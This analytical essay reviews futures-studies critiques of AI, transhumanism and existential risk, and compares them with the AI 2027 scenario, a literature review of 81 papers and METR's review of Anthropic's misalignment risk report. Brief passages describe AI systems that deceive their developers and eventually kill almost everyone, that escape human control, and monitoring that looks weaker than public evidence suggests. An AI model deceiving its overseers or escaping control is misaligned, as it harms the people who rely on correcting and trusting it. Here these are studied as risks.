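Milojević and Inayatullah (2026), in *Love, Power, and Spirit*, start from their own lives. Milojević, a futurist who grew up in Yugoslavia, had long distrusted technology. She warmed to ChatGPT because it saved her the time and money she had spent on copy editors to correct her non-standard English, although it sometimes makes her sound like a British bureaucrat. Inayatullah traces his interest to a film he saw at school, in which a couple walking through a forest to romantic music turn out to be robots.

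Milojević and Inayatullah's most concrete criticism of present-day technology concerns drop-down menus. Someone born in Yugoslavia who has to select a country of birth may find only countries that exist now. They argue that whoever wrote the list made a political choice, often without noticing it. This criticism is practical because a designer can check it and fix the problem by adding a box marked "other".

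They then describe four futures, ordered by how much changes. In the first, the "Wild West Web" or "Techbrotopia", nothing essential changes. Corporations prey on users in the name of freedom, secure jobs disappear, and the wealthy get richer. In the second, "Don't Rock the Virtual Boat", change is marginal. Governments regulate as little as they can for fear of missing the AI revolution. Some countries bring in a basic income, and small firms do well, but wealth remains concentrated. In the third, the adaptive future, communities run cooperative AI platforms, AI tutors free teachers to act as coaches, and everyone shares in the wealth. In the fourth and most radical, humans, AI and spirit co-evolve. People come to value intuitive and spiritual knowledge alongside data, and AI helps them become more aware. Participants at a workshop in Thailand imagined something like this, a holographic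 AI Buddha that would offer moral guidance.

The article ends with a CLA table, given here in shortened form:

| Layer | Current reality | Transformed reality |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | Data extraction, exclusion and insecure work | AI tutors, learning everywhere and global democracy |
| Social causes | Late capitalism, with wealth at the centre | A digital commons and global rules for equity |
| Worldview | Faith in technology, and AI as a neutral tool | Ecological thinking and many ways of knowing |
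| Myth or metaphor | "Surveillance Monster", "Bureaucratic Assistant" | "Relational Mirror", "Partner in Evolution" |

The right-hand column describes what the two writers want. It combines the third scenario with the fourth, which they call their preferred future. Futurists often work this way, and it does no harm as long as readers do not mistake the column for a finding about where AI is going.

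The left-hand column is also selective. Milojević and Inayatullah report that people in their workshops and dialogues have called AI a "guardian angel" and a "liberator of souls" as well as a monster and a bureaucrat, but only the monster and the bureaucrat appear under current reality. The idea of AI as a partner in evolution comes up in the story of one senior futurist, who had felt that using AI was cheating and came to think of it as grace. Milojević and Inayatullah do not say how many people took part in the workshops or how many chose each metaphor, so the table shows which metaphors they find useful rather than which ones are common.

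The scale itself is flawed because the futures improve as the amount of change increases, which makes the most radical future the best one. An AI system that escaped human control would be a very radical change, but none of the four scenarios includes it. In the first scenario, AI does harm because corporations and misogynists use it that way. Milojević and Inayatullah quote with approval Asli Simsek's view that the challenge is "not to control intelligence, but to grow our own". They believe that AI amplifies whatever people bring to it, and if so, this may be good advice. But if an AI system could pursue aims that nobody gave it, people would also need some means of control, and a reader who planned with these four scenarios would have no reason to prepare any.

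Milojević and Inayatullah rely heavily on two deaths to argue that digital exclusion can kill. Hamid Khazaei, a 24-year-old Iranian asylum seeker in Australia's offshore detention system, died after officials delayed his transfer to hospital for a treatable leg infection. Wishma Sandamali, a Sri Lankan woman who had sought protection from domestic violence, died in detention in Japan after, according to activists, staff denied her adequate medical care. Milojević and Inayatullah write that the algorithm had no field for "help needed", but they do not identify an algorithm in either case. They also call the link from digital omission to such deaths "measurable" but provide no measurement. Both cases are evidence of the harm indifferent officials can cause, but they do not show that AI was involved in either.

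### A scenario with dates

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows a fictional American company, roughly month by month, as its AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors. In early 2026, AI assistants make the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without them. By March 2027, the company has an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers.

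The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, and AI systems that have been deceiving their developers eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down, builds systems whose reasoning people can follow, and keeps control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors supported the story with separate forecasts on subjects such as computing power and the speed of AI research.

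*AI 2027* was written to show what rapid progress might look like, in enough detail for people to prepare and to say where they disagree. Milojević and Inayatullah wrote to widen the range of futures that people think worth working for. Their preferred future, which they call the Mycelium Network, would not help much in deciding how soon a government needs emergency powers over AI developers, nor would *AI 2027* help much in deciding what schools should be for once AI tutors are common.

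*AI 2027* makes dated predictions that can turn out to be wrong. In the spring of 2027, anyone will be able to check whether AI programmers of the kind it describes exist. One missed date would not refute the whole scenario. Its authors have explained that 2027 was roughly their single most likely year when they published, and that their median estimates were later. Critics can also challenge the mechanism directly, for example by showing that faster coding does little to speed up research. A story with so many details will almost certainly get some wrong, so the fair test is whether the main causal steps occur in about the order and at about the speed described.

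Milojević and Inayatullah give no dates for their four scenarios, so a missed date cannot prove the scenarios wrong. Their diagnosis can still be wrong, as it seems to be where they blame algorithms for the two deaths. Their central claim, that the outcome depends less on the technology than on the awareness people bring to it, can also be wrong. To test it, researchers would need to compare similar AI systems built or used with different values and see how much the results differed. Milojević and Inayatullah's preferred future could also fail because the people who would have to live in it do not want it. Many teachers, for instance, might not want to become coaches, and researchers could ask them now.

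## What can a critique of worldviews show about transhumanism and existential risk?

Transhumanism and existential risk come up repeatedly in arguments about advanced AI. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to move beyond their present biological limits. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Critical futurists ask why these ideas appeal to the people who hold them, and some go further and call the ideas fantasies. They specialise in explaining the appeal, but they would need evidence about machines to show that the ideas are fantasies.

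### Slaughter's case against technoscience

Slaughter (2024), in *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma*, responds to the rush of money and excitement that followed the release of ChatGPT. He blames technoscience, his term both for science, technology and the market working as one system and for the outlook of people who treat its products as progress. Adapting a list of its attributes from Richard King's book *Here Be Monsters*, he says people who think this way overlook the social and political conditions in which engineers invent things, deny how far technologies shape human life, and come to think of human beings as complicated machines. The effects can take years to show, by which time even governments struggle to resist.

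Slaughter thinks digital technology has passed through four stages in about 20 years: enabling, dependency, vulnerability and threat. In 1995, Nicholas Negroponte of MIT's Media Lab promised that the digital age would harmonise and empower. People then came to rely on the internet, and criminals learned to exploit that reliance. Slaughter now sees successive waves of technology as a danger to the whole human enterprise. He argues that each new capability helps criminals as well as legitimate users. For example, the language models that help office workers write have also given scammers better tools.

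The sequence describes online fraud well, but it is less well supported as a general pattern because Slaughter does not look for technologies that stopped partway through it. People have depended on electricity grids for a century and are vulnerable when the grids fail, but few regard them as a threat.

Slaughter also considers what governments might do. In 2023, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed three overlapping international regimes, one to establish the facts about AI risk, one to prevent an arms race and one to manage disruption. Slaughter calls such proposals "necessary and welcome", but says that most come from people who share the technoscientific outlook or do not know it exists. His example is the AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li, who described AI as a piece of software that people make, deploy and govern. Slaughter thinks this treats technology as neutral, as if politics became relevant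 only afterwards. He wants public bodies to question proposed technologies in depth, and he endorses King's suggestion that the most powerful techniques should stay in the public sphere.

The criticism has some practical use, because someone who thinks of AI as a neutral product might never consider public control. But it does not show that the other proposals would fail. For example, President Biden's 2023 order required companies to share test results with the government before releasing AI systems. Such tests could identify a dangerous system whatever its designers believed about progress.

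### How limited are the machines?

Slaughter also says that the term "artificial intelligence" contains a category error because it puts machines in a class to which they cannot belong. He regards intelligence as a human capability with many dimensions and no machine equivalent. He prefers the term "machine learning" for systems that work within "pre-defined structures of formal reasoning and calculation". He expects the devices to get faster but says "they will never be conscious". He borrows the writer Evgeny Morozov's argument that human thought joins formal logic to emotion, which needs a sense of the past and future that machines lack. The paper ends with a 2023 television documentary in which a presenter performed a comedy routine written by ChatGPT and nobody laughed.

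Even so, Slaughter writes that the long-term risks are "quite possibly existential". He can hold both views because he expects people to do the damage. In a shorter article, *Questioning the Primacy of Technoscience*, he says the "Achilles Heel" of any advanced technology is that it extends the reach of bad actors everywhere.

This leaves out a machine that does harm by pursuing a goal in a way nobody would want. Such a machine need not be conscious. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Dejan Grba, 2025) severely criticises speculation about AI, but it describes a version of this worry from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Russell's version, a system with wide control over the physical world does harm through simple reasoning rather than a will to power, because it optimises a fixed objective and ignores everything else people care about.

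Inayatullah, who expected robots to gain legal rights, has been more open than Slaughter to the idea of machine minds. He could be right about the law even if Slaughter is right about consciousness, since companies already have legal rights without being conscious. But Slaughter, who founded critical futures studies, and Inayatullah, who invented its best-known method, still disagree about what a machine could become, and examining their worldviews will not show which of them is right.

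Slaughter credits the category-error argument to Jennifer Gidley, a psychologist and former president of the World Futures Studies Federation. In *Contrasting Human Futures*, Gidley (2017) called AI an oxymoron and machine superintelligence "a science fiction concept", and wrote that machine capability "will always be limited by the design and programming of its inventors". She also suggested that enthusiasm about machines overtaking humans might be about to end in a fifth "AI winter", a period of disappointment after hype, but the release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off a boom.

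In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Nobody had a proof before then, so no programmer could have written one into Claude.

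Slaughter could fairly answer that a proof in Lean is formal reasoning, which is what he said machines do. The proof also doesn't show that Claude feels anything or could write a good joke. But if "limited" machines can help settle a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for more than 160 years, we learn little about what they can do by calling them limited. Someone estimating the risk needs to know what a system can do, and doesn't have to decide whether to call it intelligent.

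### Two histories of transhumanism

Gidley divides thinking about human futures into two streams, and says she is deliberately oversimplifying. People in the "technotopian" stream see a human being as a mechanism and want to improve it with drugs, genes and machines. She traces this stream partly to French thinkers such as Descartes, La Mettrie and Condorcet. People in the "human-centred" stream want humans to develop through education, culture and spiritual growth while looking after the Earth. She traces this stream to German idealists and romantics such as Goethe and Schelling.

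She also argues that today's transhumanists have appropriated the term. The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, proposed "transhumanism" in 1957 for "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He was inspired by the spiritual evolution described by his friend Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and was not thinking of implants or uploaded minds.

In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, himself a transhumanist, instead traces the movement to rational humanism, a tradition based on science and critical reason rather than religious authority. He names Newton, Locke, Kant and Condorcet among its sources. Bostrom associates Condorcet with modern thought's break from religious revelation, while Gidley's history associates him with its dehumanising side.

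Histories like these are genealogies in Inayatullah's sense. Gidley's shows that people had ideas about surpassing human limits without technology, and that a society could fund those instead. Her evidence that these ideas would work is mixed, ranging from research on mature adult reasoning to Michael Murphy's archive of 10,000 studies of "supernormal" experiences among mystics, martial artists and athletes. Neither history would help a patient decide whether to take a drug that slowed ageing, because that depends on what the drug does and whether a longer life is worth having.

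Sorting people by worldview can also hide what they think about risk. In *Questioning the Primacy of Technoscience*, Slaughter lists Bostrom among the "high-tech boosters" of general AI. He then objects that the risks are existential, as if Bostrom had missed this. Gidley had already pointed out that Bostrom regularly warns of extinction and is not simply an optimist about technology.

### Three manifestos

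Researchers outside critical futures studies have examined the same beliefs. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) use Sheila Jasanoff's concept of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared vision of the society that science and technology could bring about, which institutions help sustain. The concept is close to an image of the future. The paper compares one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represents people worried about existential risk, and the investor Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics focused on present harms such as surveillance and exploited labour.

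Oldenburg and Papyshev asked four questions of each text, and their answers come down to this:

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What future does the text describe? | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly control superintelligence | Abundance through endless growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities, or that people refuse to build |
| What does it value? | Safety and survival | Ambition, markets and builders | Care, justice and shared authority |
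| What is technology? | A power that could escape its makers | The solution to every material problem | A political tool that should follow community needs |
| What happens if people ignore the advice? | Catastrophe | Stagnation | Deeper inequality |

They conclude that all three texts are deterministic, including DAIR's, even though DAIR rejects determinism. Each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This finding is a useful check on critics who believe that only their opponents have a worldview.

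"Deterministic" is too strong, however. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without treatment is making a conditional prediction so that someone can act. MIRI's call for an international "off switch" would make no sense if its staff thought the outcome was fixed. Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing when they say that each camp presents one decisive remedy and neglects the rest. They acknowledge that three texts give only a snapshot of the debate.

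Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend that governments rely less on grand predictions and more on observed results. Officials would record the harms and benefits of existing systems, run pilot programmes and revise the rules as they learned. The two acknowledge the obvious objection that nobody may be able to observe a catastrophe until it is too late. They point out that nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island, but accept that an AI which had taken control might leave no second chance. They do not settle whether the comparison with nuclear power holds. Much of the case for acting early depends on that question, which cannot be answered by comparing manifestos.

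### Eighty-one papers

For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked at academic work instead of manifestos. On 27 September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers on AI and existential risk. They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates, and discarded papers that did not fit their criteria, which left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

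Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people, often as a rival. Many also linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar states, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire them. The papers often gave dates and probabilities. One author argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another gave a 5% chance of human-level AI within a few years. Bareis and his co-authors think such figures make guesses look objective and turn the people making them into "experts".

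Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and politics on which AI development depends. In one exception, David Thorstad argued that shrinking transistors and growing research costs would slow any runaway improvement. In another, Leggett compared an out-of-control AI to the corporate market, a machine that people have already built and that pursues a single goal, a return on capital.

The omission matters because a shortage of chips or electricity could delay dangerous systems, and anyone who predicts when they will arrive should take this into account. But Bareis and his colleagues go further and conclude that these futures are "wishful-worries", problems it would be nice to have compared with the agonies of the present, and not plausible outcomes that policymakers must prioritise.

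The papers Bareis and colleagues read do not support that step. If 81 papers argue badly for a risk, they give readers no good reason to believe in it, but the risk could still be real. The sample is also a poor place to look for the best arguments, because it excludes the blogs, books and commentaries that Bareis and colleagues say dominate the debate. They chose peer-reviewed work because they expected it to meet a higher standard, which is reasonable for a study of academic publishing but less so for a verdict on the risk.

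Their search also predates some more direct evidence by two years. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

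People who think the danger is exaggerated can fairly cite METR's conclusion about the models of July 2026. They cannot rely on it for long, because it depends on the models' limited capability, and every AI company is working to make its models more capable. The review also weakens the general charge that concerns about AI risk are speculative, because METR assessed particular models and a particular company's evidence without needing a theory of machine consciousness.

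Slaughter's worry about private power does apply here. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version, and METR wrote in the same review that those examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, anyone who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring.

### What follows from a worldview

People who fear extinction from AI could be right even if a critic shows that they grew up on science fiction, work for technology companies and think of the mind as a computer. Where a belief came from does not determine whether it is true, although it can affect how far to trust someone's word. Several of the 81 papers cite a survey in which AI experts, on average, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. If the experts share an outlook that would lead them to expect rapid progress whatever the evidence, their agreement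 is weaker evidence. But other people can check an argument about how a particular system behaves without trusting whoever made it.

Readers who discount enthusiasts' claims because of their outlook should do the same with critics' claims, and then look at the evidence on both sides. Slaughter, for example, has believed for decades that industrial civilisation is heading for collapse, so it is no surprise that he expects the next technology to make things worse.

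Some transhumanists have replied to their critics, though not to Slaughter. David Wood objects to the label "TESCREAL", which the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres use for seven movements, including transhumanism and longtermism. Wood defines longtermism as the belief that the needs of vast numbers of future people can outweigh those of people alive today. He says in *Against Contractionism* that he is a transhumanist but not a longtermist. He wants to prevent catastrophes because they would kill people who are alive now. A critic could therefore refute longtermism without refuting Wood's reason for worrying about AI.

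Slaughter's older criticism of the "binary future" fits Wood better. Wood predicts that technology will bring either "global destruction or a paradise-like sustainable superabundance", with little in between. That is a good reason to ask him about intermediate futures, such as one in which AI makes some countries richer and others more repressive, though he might have an answer.

In *The penalty of Adams*, Milan Ćirković (2026), an astronomer in Belgrade, argues against two other critics, Adam Becker and Adam Kirsch. He accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy while wanting heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. If that is Becker's position, the objection is sound, because people don't need protection from a machine that can't be built. The objection does not apply to Slaughter, who wants controls because of what people will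 do with machines that already exist. Even if superintelligence is impossible, a government could also have good reasons to regulate attempts to build it, such as the electricity they use or the personal data they take.

Ćirković adds that every future anyone might want, including Becker's, depends on humanity surviving, so somebody has to study existential risks. This is true, but it does not show how much of that study should focus on AI. Ćirković dismisses much of the fear of AI as "doomsterism". He argues that new forms of life seldom wipe out older ones. For example, simple cells survived the arrival of complex cells, and birds flourished alongside mammals. But such large groups can survive even when species within them die out, so these examples give little reassurance about humans, who are a single species.

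Wood and Ćirković are both transhumanists, but Wood wants urgent work to keep superintelligent AI from overwhelming human control, while Ćirković thinks talk of AI exterminating humanity is "unsupported nonsense". Transhumanism is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous someone thinks AI is. Ćirković himself relies too much on worldview when he attributes Becker's call for regulation to socialist ideology.

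A worldview matters more when it is part of a definition. Grba reads Bostrom's 2002 essay *Existential Risks* as counting it an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches technological maturity or never spreads beyond Earth. On that reading, a world that lived fairly and sustainably for a million years with roughly today's technology would belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust, though many people would be content to live in it. Whether it would be a disaster never to settle other planets depends on what people value, while whether AI is likely to kill everyone is a question of fact. Someone can therefore reject Bostrom's values about space settlement and still share his fears about AI.
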